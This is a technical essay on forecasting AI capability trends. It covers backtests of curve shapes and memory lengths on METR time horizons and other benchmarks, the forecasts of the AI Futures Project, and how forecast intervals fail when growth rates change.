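A close fit to past data is a poor substitute for testing a trend on later results. Two common measures of fit favour opposite memory lengths. The total squared error around a line favours short windows, because dropping results never increases it, and a line through two results has no error. R², the share of the variation that a line explains, favours long windows, because they contain more growth while the noise stays the same. If a horizon doubles every four months and a new result arrives every two months with noise of half a doubling, a line through one year of results has an R² of about 0.80, and a line through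 five years has about 0.99.

Fit to past scores is also a poor way to choose a curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a straight line and two kinds of levelling-off curve to the record scores on each benchmark, and chooses among them with a criterion similar to the BIC. The straight line fit best by this criterion on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (ten data points) and MATH (nine), but it must eventually predict impossible scores because it keeps rising past 100%.

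Goodness of fit can rule out very bad curve shapes, but it can't always separate the plausible ones. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. An exponential had an R² of 0.87, a hyperbolic curve 0.82 and a straight line in minutes 0.46. The exponential and hyperbolic curves are too close to separate on fit alone. The paper favors the exponential partly because the date at which the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity varied a lot when the data were resampled. That is a good practical reason to choose the exponential, but a stable curve can still be wrong.

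Backtests of trends come in two main kinds. In an expanding-window test, the forecaster fits a trend to the earliest results, forecasts the later ones, adds the next result to the training data and repeats. Each fit uses all the results so far, so the test compares types of curve. In a rolling test, the oldest result drops out whenever a new one is added, so the memory length stays the same. To choose a memory length, a forecaster has to run rolling tests with several lengths and score them all on the same outcomes.

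### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran an expanding-window test in April 2026. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the machine-learning benchmark. On each measure it compared eight curves, where y is the score and t the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the slope |
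|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Changes once, with a possible jump in level |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Changes at most once, at a date found in the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
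| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

METR's horizons are on a log scale here, so the single line means exponential growth in minutes. The curve called "exponential" means the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The first training sets ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2, which gave each curve at least four or five results to fit. Epoch AI measured the errors on the next result and on all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast horizon before running the comparison, because choosing afterwards would have let it pick whichever of the five horizons favoured a preferred curve.

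It also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. With daily values, a burst of releases doesn't get extra weight. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

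The reasoning split had the lowest errors on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. To test how robust this ranking was, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn (or each tenth of the days, for daily data) and scored the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. The threshold is low, since a curve in a series of 20 or fewer results can meet it by beating the winner in a single trial. But a much higher threshold would be hard to set with so few models.

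On WeirdML V2, the single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reward the model. The difference could also come from the data, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Its first forecast dates from after they arrived, so no curve was tested on forecasting the change itself.

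Epoch AI included no S-curve and required its smooth curves to bend upwards or stay straight, so a slowdown could appear only as a second line less steep than the first. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant rate on three measures, but it doesn't show how well a curve that levels off would have predicted the results.

### What could a forecaster have known?

Epoch AI used hindsight when it chose to split models into reasoning and non-reasoning. Anyone could tell at launch that OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, but a forecaster in 2024 could also have sorted models by developer, size or price, and the main difficulty was knowing which of these labels would matter.

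The piecewise line is closer than the reasoning split to what a real forecaster could have done. Its break was estimated only from the results available at each date, and it used a second slope only if that improved the BIC. Some of the reasoning split's advantage over the piecewise line must therefore come from hindsight.

When the ECI test began in June 2024, no reasoning models had been released, so nobody could have fitted a line to them. A forecaster looking six months ahead could only extend the existing trend or guess that it would change. Too few reasoning models were released later that year to estimate a new slope, so forecasters could fit a separate trend to them only during 2025, when growth had already been fast for months.

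For a forecast made today, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models amounts to using a short memory. All the leading models now reason, so only the reasoning line matters, and that line uses only results from reasoning models since September 2024. Epoch AI's result on three measures therefore indirectly supports starting the estimation window at the break. But a forecaster still has to recognise the next break unaided.

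### A curve instead of a short memory

With a curved trend, a forecaster can keep all the old results and still let the slope change. For the quadratic, the current slope is

slope now = b + 2cT

where T is the time since the first result. Old results help to estimate c, the amount of bending, and don't simply pull the current slope back towards the old rate.

This flexibility makes the slope estimate less precise. In a long series of evenly spaced results, the quadratic's slope at the newest end has about four times the standard error of a straight line's slope through the same data. The earlier worked case had five years of results, one every two months, with noise of half a doubling. A quadratic through all of them estimates the current slope with a standard error of 0.020 doublings per month, almost the same as a straight line through the last two years (0.019).

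The two methods also make similar mistakes after a sudden break. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four a year ago, the quadratic's slope is on average only halfway from the old rate to the new one. Its total slope error is 0.056, compared with 0.057 for the two-year line. Two years ahead, the quadratic is typically off by 1.5 doublings, compared with 1.7 for the two-year line and 1.2 for the best window. If there was no break, fitting an unnecessary bend raises the error to 0.9 doublings, from 0.3 for a straight line through all five years. The quadratic does much better when growth has sped up steadily, because it then has no bias, but a forecaster has to assume that the speed-up will continue.

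*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits METR's time horizon data with a Bayesian model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It tries four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing between them. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

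| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

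The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months for a time horizon of one month and by more than two and a half years for a time horizon of 125 years. Each curve was scored by hiding one observation at a time and predicting it from the others, including later ones. This tests how well a curve fills gaps in past data, so curves that diverge only in the future can all score well.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. When the analyst added the older models, the curves still fit nearly equally well, and all the smooth ones fit poorly around a visible kink where growth sped up. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

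### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has made the main argument for an upward bend. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length and so have no finite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Separately, AI that helps with AI research could speed up the progress behind the trend, while limits on chips, investment or energy could slow it.

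The argument about infinite horizons concerns the end of the trend and doesn't establish when the bend begins. Horizons could grow exponentially for years first. Near-term results are also a weak test. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. Then

time for n doublings = D(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4 months (D = 4) and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), five doublings take 16.4 months, compared with 20 at a constant rate. One noisy measurement could hide that difference. Fifteen doublings take 32 months instead of 60, and under the accelerating trend the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

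Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used the model to estimate when there would be an "automated coder", an AI that a company would sooner keep than its human programmers. The model gave 2029. A plain exponential moved the date to 2034, but an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Shortening the memory therefore removed four of the five years that switching to a plain exponential had added.

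Kokotajlo didn't treat the recent speed-up as evidence for his curve. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones where nobody expected an infinite score, and he thought companies had been expanding reinforcement learning at an unsustainable pace. He expected a slowdown within a year or two.

The group's forecasts have been both too high and too low. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential line for the horizon at 80% success. That August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the line reached four hours by the end of the year. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was 42 minutes, two and a half doublings below the four-hour forecast. Another commenter noted that *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, when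 the best score was 75%.

By spring 2026, the forecasts were instead moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of events at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

The August update also relied less on time horizons. The group said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, and that people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should bend. It preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and modeled uplift minus one as growing exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19,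 which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The five-month doubling time depended on how much weight to give the long-run trend against recent data. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the second survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's long-run trend. The group therefore recalculated as if Mythos Preview had arrived when that trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to other researchers. From the same starting point, doubling times of about two, 3.5 and five months give an automated coder after about 8, 15 and 21 months, respectively.

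Even a model built to project accelerating progress predicted the acceleration too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the version of the model by Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

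The update forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. A linear extension of recent progress in choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. When it also required them to match an earlier data point, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecasts became later, because many of the histories that matched November alone were growing too fast.

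thezvi (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in an assumed acceleration can greatly change the date. That caution seems right for forecasts that rest so heavily on one company and a few months. The miss in November is stronger evidence that growth sped up than that any particular curve describes what comes next.

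### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, defends the opposite bend. It fits METR's record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025, with

horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁ × date + δ₂))

This curve starts nearly exponential, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off at γ. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any inflection was far in the future, so the paper concluded that existing forecasts of exponential growth were fragile.

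An S-curve of this form is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling can be estimated from models released near that point. The nearest record-setters were o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4 in July, with 110 minutes. The curve typically missed the data by only about five minutes, so its ceiling must be roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the same tasks, but its error bar was too wide to rule out the curve on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval that started at 5.3 hours, and the interval for Mythos Preview in April started at 8.5 hours. Both intervals are entirely above the ceiling, so the plain S-curve failed within months.

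The S-curve had fitted so well because of how the paper measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a horizon twice the predicted value counts as the same error in 2020 as in 2025. The paper instead fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20% adds about 750 to that total, while missing a five-minute horizon by 100% adds 25. The early models therefore hardly affect the curve, and the fit has a short memory even though it uses data going back to 2019.

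The paper's main model has two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fit put the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The model is based on a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together. The product grows fastest early on, when every factor is growing exponentially. Its growth rate drops each time a factor passes its inflection and stops contributing, until the last one levels off. A run of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one long exponential, but growth ends if no new breakthroughs follow.

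This is a sensible account of how exponential trends can stop, but METR's data don't favor it over steady growth. The theorem implies a growth rate that falls over time, whereas horizons have been doubling faster since 2024. The fitted version can reproduce a speed-up only because reasoning switches on partway through. The paper reports an average squared error of 204 for its S-curves and 2,875 for a version that replaces them with exponentials. But when γ₂ is zero, the exponential version becomes METR's simple exponential, which scored 340. The exponential version can therefore fit at least as well as METR's curve, so its eightfold larger error must come from how the paper estimated it. The paper warns that these comparisons are unfair.

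The two-part curve needs a longer test because it stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until early July 2026 and levelled off only afterwards. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes gives about five hours for July. The curve's reasoning term was then at half its ceiling, so it could at most double, and base ability had less than one doubling left. The curve's overall ceiling is therefore probably around ten hours and certainly below twenty. METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in April, and the November results from Kinniment and colleagues showed no sign of the predicted levelling off.

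Past results can't rule out an S-curve with a later inflection, because well before that point the curve is almost identical to an exponential. For the same reason, it gives a forecaster no useful warning until growth has begun to slow.

### Other AI backtests

Older tests mostly predicted scores from computing power. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computing power as those in the fit. Its forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, missed by an average of 6 percentage points, while its forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks missed by an average of 18. The paper predates reasoning models, but its results are still a good reason to forecast an index rather than a single benchmark.

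In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models. They then used release dates to forecast models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons, and used those ratings to forecast benchmark scores. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, at the start of 2026. This was slightly too high, as Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models think for longer.

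Some early 2026 forecasts of time horizons, including Cotra's, were too low. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that growth on OpenAI's internal work was slower than METR's trend, so a trend can underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating it on real work in the same year.

### Comparing memory lengths directly

Researchers have compared window lengths and smoothing constants on the same outcomes for other technologies, but none of these AI studies does so. The ten horizons listed in *WeirdML Time Horizons* allow a small version of that test. The table shows forecasts for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours on this benchmark (interval 22 to 62 hours). Each forecast extends a straight line on a log scale, fitted only to models released by the date in the first column.

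| Forecast made in | All results since June 2023 | Latest four results | Reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45 hours | 52 hours | 13 hours |
| June 2025 | 41 hours | 33 hours | 18 hours |
| August 2025 | 38 hours | 21 hours | 21 hours |
| November 2025 | 36 hours | 34 hours | 25 hours |

The long memory did best at every date. The short-memory forecast also swung widely, falling from 52 hours to 21 in four months as individual results entered and left the window. The typical error in forecasting only the next result was 0.17 doublings with all the data and 0.26 with the latest four results, over the five forecasts where the two methods differed.

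The line through reasoning models was much too low because the first of them, o1-preview, was far above the earlier trend. A line that starts from such a high point rises too slowly until enough later models outweigh it. This division worked best on three of Epoch AI's measures but would have been the worst choice here throughout 2025.

However, WeirdML is the benchmark where Epoch AI found no acceleration, which favours a long memory. On METR's horizons, where growth did speed up, the forecast from the shortest window came closest to the April estimate for Mythos Preview. The table also uses horizons that WeirdML's author calculated in 2026, so each past forecast relies on slightly better data than anyone had at the time.

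## Are forecast intervals still right when growth rates change?

The WeirdML test scored single-number forecasts, but forecasters also have to say how far off those numbers might be. They usually do this with an interval, such as METR's range of dates for month-long tasks. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, so calibrated 95% intervals have 95% coverage. Intervals that are calibrated while growth is steady can miss almost every outcome once growth changes.

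### Four sources of error

A forecast of AI progress can go wrong because of noise in the scores, error in the fitted slope, the wrong choice of model, or a break in the trend after the forecast date. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that divides forecast uncertainty into the first three. Future breaks need separate treatment because more data on the old trend reduces uncertainty about its slope but doesn't make a break less likely.

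Errors in the slope also move a forecast date much further than errors in the level, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's o1. If o1's 39-minute horizon were really half as long, their forecast date for a 167-hour horizon would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days based only on resampling tasks and runs. They varied more inputs when forecasting the date AI would reach a 167-hour horizon, as the table shows.

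| Source of error | Interval for the doubling time | Interval for the 167-hour date |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scores | Tasks and runs | Tasks, runs and human times |
| Error in the slope | Only the part due to tasks and runs | Also the choice of AI models in the series |
| Choice of model | No | Only weighting and regularisation settings |
| Future breaks | No | No |

The date forecast centred on late 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues said the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they call "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". They thought limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat, while training models to act as agents would more likely speed it up. They also expected AI to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring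 forward the date when AI can do month-long tasks.

METR's latest trend predicts a 167-hour horizon in September 2027, more than a year before the 80% interval begins. The interval for the doubling time has been more accurate, since it contains the January 2026 revision's estimate of 196.5 days for all results since 2019. But it describes average past growth, and many readers wanted an interval for future growth. Kwa and colleagues also made a separate forecast from the 2024–2025 trend, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but they trusted it much less because it was based on six models.

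The choice of model can affect the width of a forecast interval as much as noise does. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval for the date of a one-month horizon that is 14 months wide if the trend is a straight line and 19 months wide if it is quadratic. A forecaster who thinks the two shapes equally likely needs an interval of about 23 months, from late April 2027 to late March 2029. Averaging the two lower limits and the two upper limits would give only 16 or 17 months, because it ignores the disagreement between the curves. The analyst warns that all these intervals are too narrow, since the model treats the human times as exactly known.

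### How fast should an interval widen?

Holt's method has a formula for this. It is easiest to derive if we write each update in terms of e, the latest one-step forecast error:

new level = old level + old slope + α × e

new slope = old slope + β × e

Here α is the level constant, as before, and β is the fraction of the error that goes into the slope. It equals α × γ, where γ is the slope constant used earlier. (It is unrelated to the β in METR's logistic curve and to Brown's discount factor, and Castle and colleagues call it δ.)

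A surprise that arrives j steps before the target date raises the level by α times its size and then adds β times its size at each of the j remaining steps. Its total effect is α + βj. Squaring these effects and adding them up, along with the surprise on the target date itself, gives the variance of a forecast h steps ahead:

variance = σ² [1 + (h − 1)(α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the one-step errors. *Forecasting with ETS models*, a textbook section on the family of smoothing models that includes Holt's, builds the interval by going k standard deviations either side of the forecast. For 95% coverage with normal errors, k is 1.96. The formula assumes that errors add to the forecast. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* notes that a version with multiplicative errors gives the same forecasts but different intervals. Additive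 errors suit horizons on a log scale, where an error of one doubling is the same size at any level.

The table applies the formula to results that arrive every two months. It keeps α = 0.45 and σ = 0.67 doublings from the earlier example of a drifting slope and varies only the slope constant.

| Slope constant γ | β | 95% interval six months ahead | 95% interval two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
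| 0 | 0 | ±1.6 doublings | ±2.4 doublings |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | ±1.6 doublings | ±3.5 doublings |
| 0.29 | 0.13 | ±1.8 doublings | ±5.9 doublings |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | ±2.3 doublings | ±12.5 doublings |

The slope constant γ hardly affects the interval's width six months ahead, but it changes the width fivefold two years ahead. The width eventually grows with the square root of the horizon if γ = 0, and with the horizon to the power of 1.5 if γ is any larger.

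A forecaster who picks a low slope constant to keep the forecast steady also assumes that the growth rate will hardly change, which makes the interval narrow. METR's four results from 2025 were compatible with any constant from 0 to 0.3, so a forecaster could have justified an interval of ±2.4 doublings or one more than twice as wide.

### What intervals cover in practice

The formula assumes that α, β and σ are known and that the model is correct. Neither is true with real data, and smoothing intervals are too narrow. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that nominal 95% intervals from smoothing models covered only 71% to 87% of held-out results, so they missed about three to six times as often as they should have.

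*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found the same problem in 1,001 series. About the right share of the data used for fitting fell outside the intervals, but for most series, horizons and methods, a much larger share of later outcomes did. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that forecasters usually calculate intervals as if the best-fitting model were true, and that forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests.

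The M4 competition asked entrants for intervals as well as forecasts. Before rescaling for each series, its score for a 95% interval was

score = width + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

and lower scores were better. Castle and colleagues submitted 90% intervals, whose coverage was off by 1.3 percentage points on yearly series, 2.1 on quarterly ones and 4.8 on hourly ones. After the competition they rebuilt them as 95% intervals. They took the standard formula for their autoregressive model and widened it by an amount chosen on held-back data. Coverage was then within 0.2 points of 95% on the yearly series and within 0.5 points overall.

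Intervals can be well calibrated across a large collection of series, but Castle and colleagues still saw coverage vary with the period they held back, perhaps more than they expected. They also examined 630,515 yearly model errors. The errors looked normally distributed within two standard deviations of zero, but large errors were more common than a normal distribution would produce, which Castle and colleagues attribute to occasional breaks.

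The M4 average covers 23,000 yearly series, so when the growth rate changes in a few of them, hits in the rest offset the misses. With only one AI series, a change can make every outstanding forecast miss at once.

### A speed-up the day after the forecast

The earlier worked case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months for five years, with a result every two months and noise of half a doubling. A forecaster fits a straight line to the 31 results. The 95% interval for a result m months later is

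forecast ± 1.96 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/31 + (30 + m)²/9920)

The 1 under the root represents noise in the new result, and the other two terms represent error in the fitted level and slope. Five years of data determine the slope well, so the last term is small and the interval barely widens with time.

Growth now speeds up to one doubling every four months, starting on the day of the forecast, so the results get ahead of the forecast by 0.107 doublings a month. The table compares this gap with the fixed-slope interval and with two intervals from Holt's formula, which let the slope drift. The large drift typically changes the slope over a year by as much as this speed-up does, and the small drift by half as much. All figures except the percentages are in doublings.

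| Months after the forecast | Average gap | Fixed-slope interval | Chance a result falls inside it | Small drift | Large drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | ±1.06 | 78% | ±1.43 | ±1.79 |
| 10 | 1.07 | ±1.07 | 50% | ±1.74 | ±2.47 |
| 18 | 1.93 | ±1.10 | 7% | ±2.59 | ±4.25 |
| 24 | 2.57 | ±1.13 | 1% | ±3.38 | ±5.85 |

After ten months, the average result falls outside the fixed-slope interval. By two years, an interval that should cover 95% of results covers about 1%. The forecaster expected the horizon to grow to between 5 and 24 times its starting length, but it grew to 64 times.

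The other two intervals both contain the outcome, but they are too wide to be very informative. With the small drift, the interval for two years of growth runs from almost no growth to 112-fold growth. With the large drift, it runs from a fifth of the starting value to about 620 times that value, even though a frontier series can't fall.

Under M4's scoring rule, where lower is better, the small-drift interval scores 6.8 two years ahead whether or not growth speeds up. The fixed-slope interval scores 2.3 if growth stays the same and about 60 if it speeds up. Ignoring noise in the outcome, the wider small-drift interval is the better choice if the chance of such a speed-up is above about 8%. A forecaster of AI progress would find it hard to justify a lower estimate.

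The size of the drift is harder to justify. If the slope of METR's series has changed once in about seven years, by 0.107 doublings per month, that suggests a typical drift of 0.04 over one year, a little less than the small drift in the table. But one change is very little evidence, and the true figure could plausibly be half that or many times larger. The error formula for random walks with drift, which worked well on technology costs, doesn't help here because it allows for random changes in the level but assumes a constant growth rate.

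### Putting future breaks into the forecast

A forecaster can assume that the slope usually stays fixed and occasionally jumps, rather than drifting all the time. Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann developed a Bayesian method of this kind in 2006 and applied it to American interest rates. It uses past jumps to estimate how often they occur and how much they change the trend, then averages the forecast over jumps that might come before the target date.

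A rough calculation for the worked case shows how allowing for another speed-up widens the interval. One speed-up in seven years suggests about a 25% chance of another in the next two. Suppose it would always bring growth to one doubling every four months and is equally likely to start on any day. The 95% interval for growth over two years then runs from 5-fold to about 62-fold, compared with 5-fold to 24-fold for the fixed slope. The actual 64-fold growth falls just outside the wider interval because reaching it requires the speed-up to start immediately.

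This interval is much more useful than the one with a large drift, and only its upper end has moved. But it depends on the chance of a speed-up that the forecaster assumed. If that chance were 5% instead of 25%, the upper limit would fall from 62-fold to about 31-fold. Allowing for a slowdown would lower the bottom of the range, and allowing for a speed-up to one doubling every two months would raise the top. The interest-rate data covered decades and contained several breaks, which could be used to estimate the chance and size of another. METR's series has perhaps one break, so these estimates have to come from judgement or from other technologies.

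### Starting again from the latest result

Another repair waits for the forecast to fail and then corrects it. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied this approach in economic forecasting. In the simplest version that Castle and colleagues describe, the forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = model forecast + latest error

If the level has just jumped, the latest error contains the jump, so adding that error to the next forecast moves it to the new level. If nothing has changed, the error is only noise, and adding it raises the forecast variance by the variance of that noise. To limit this effect in M4, Castle and colleagues capped the correction and added only half of it to the one-step forecast. This helped substantially on quarterly, daily and hourly series and slightly on yearly ones, while gains and losses were about equal on monthly and weekly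 series.

The correction helps much less when the slope has changed. A year after the speed-up in the worked case, the fixed-slope forecast is too low by 1.29 doublings on average. Adding the latest error removes that gap, but the forecast still rises at the old rate, so a year later it is again 1.29 doublings too low. That is about half the 2.57 doublings it would have been without the correction. The corrected interval is also wider, because it has to include the noise in the result used for the correction. The average new result falls outside it after 13 months instead of ten.

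Correcting the slope in the same way would require estimating it from the two newest results. If those results are two months apart and the noise is half a doubling, the estimate has a standard error of 0.35 doublings per month, more than three times the speed-up. Estimating the slope over a longer recent period reduces this error, but the forecaster must then choose an estimation window again.

### Widening the interval after a miss

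Conformal inference doesn't assume any particular distribution for the errors. For a 90% interval, the forecaster finds the size that 90% of past errors stayed below and uses it as the half-width of the next interval. This works if old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A change in the growth rate violates that assumption, because the errors after it are larger.

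Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the target move. For intervals that should miss a fraction a of the time, the forecaster updates a working miss rate after each outcome:

new rate = old rate + s × (a − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and s is the step size. With a = 0.1 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower rate means a wider interval. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

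The paper tests adaptive conformal intervals on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using the previous 1,250 trading days of errors each time. It shows four stocks for which ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year periods for all 12 stocks.

The method also has a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. After T forecasts, if the working rate starts at a, which is below one half, the share of misses differs from a by at most

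(1 − a + s) / (T × s)

With a = 0.1 and s = 0.005, this limit after 12 forecasts is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. It falls to five percentage points after 3,620 forecasts, which would take about 600 years with a result every two months. A step size of 0.1 reduces this to 200 forecasts, or 33 years, but two misses in a row at the start would then push the working rate below zero and make the interval infinitely wide.

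Even when the growth rate doesn't change, a short series limits the coverage that intervals can provide. The coverage formula that Gibbs and Candès give for ordinary conformal intervals implies that 11 past errors can support at most 11/12, or 92%, coverage, because the widest interval available is as wide as the largest error so far. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. METR's 1.1 series had 11 record-setting models, and the first few are needed to fit the trend, so it supplies fewer than 11 errors. With so few errors, a small step size also has little effect. If the forecaster kept the same 11 errors and started at a miss rate of 0.1, the interval would not widen until the third miss in a row.

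The guarantee also covers the wrong quantity for most AI forecasts. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual one because it concerns average coverage over the whole stream of data. Intervals could be too wide for years, then miss repeatedly after a speed-up, and still have the right average coverage. Someone who wants to know when models will reach a 167-hour horizon needs one particular interval to be right. That forecast may take a year or more to resolve, and the method can't learn from it until then. For forecasts two years ahead, METR's record since 2019 contains only three periods that don't overlap.

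Intervals that are too narrow are hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster makes 12 independent forecasts with 90% intervals and rejects the method if four or more miss. Calibrated intervals would fail this check only 2.6% of the time. If the true coverage were only 75%, the check would catch the problem about one time in three. Forecasting only the next result gives more outcomes to check, but it mostly tests the noise estimate. In the worked case, the fixed-slope interval still covers 93% of results two months after growth speeds up.
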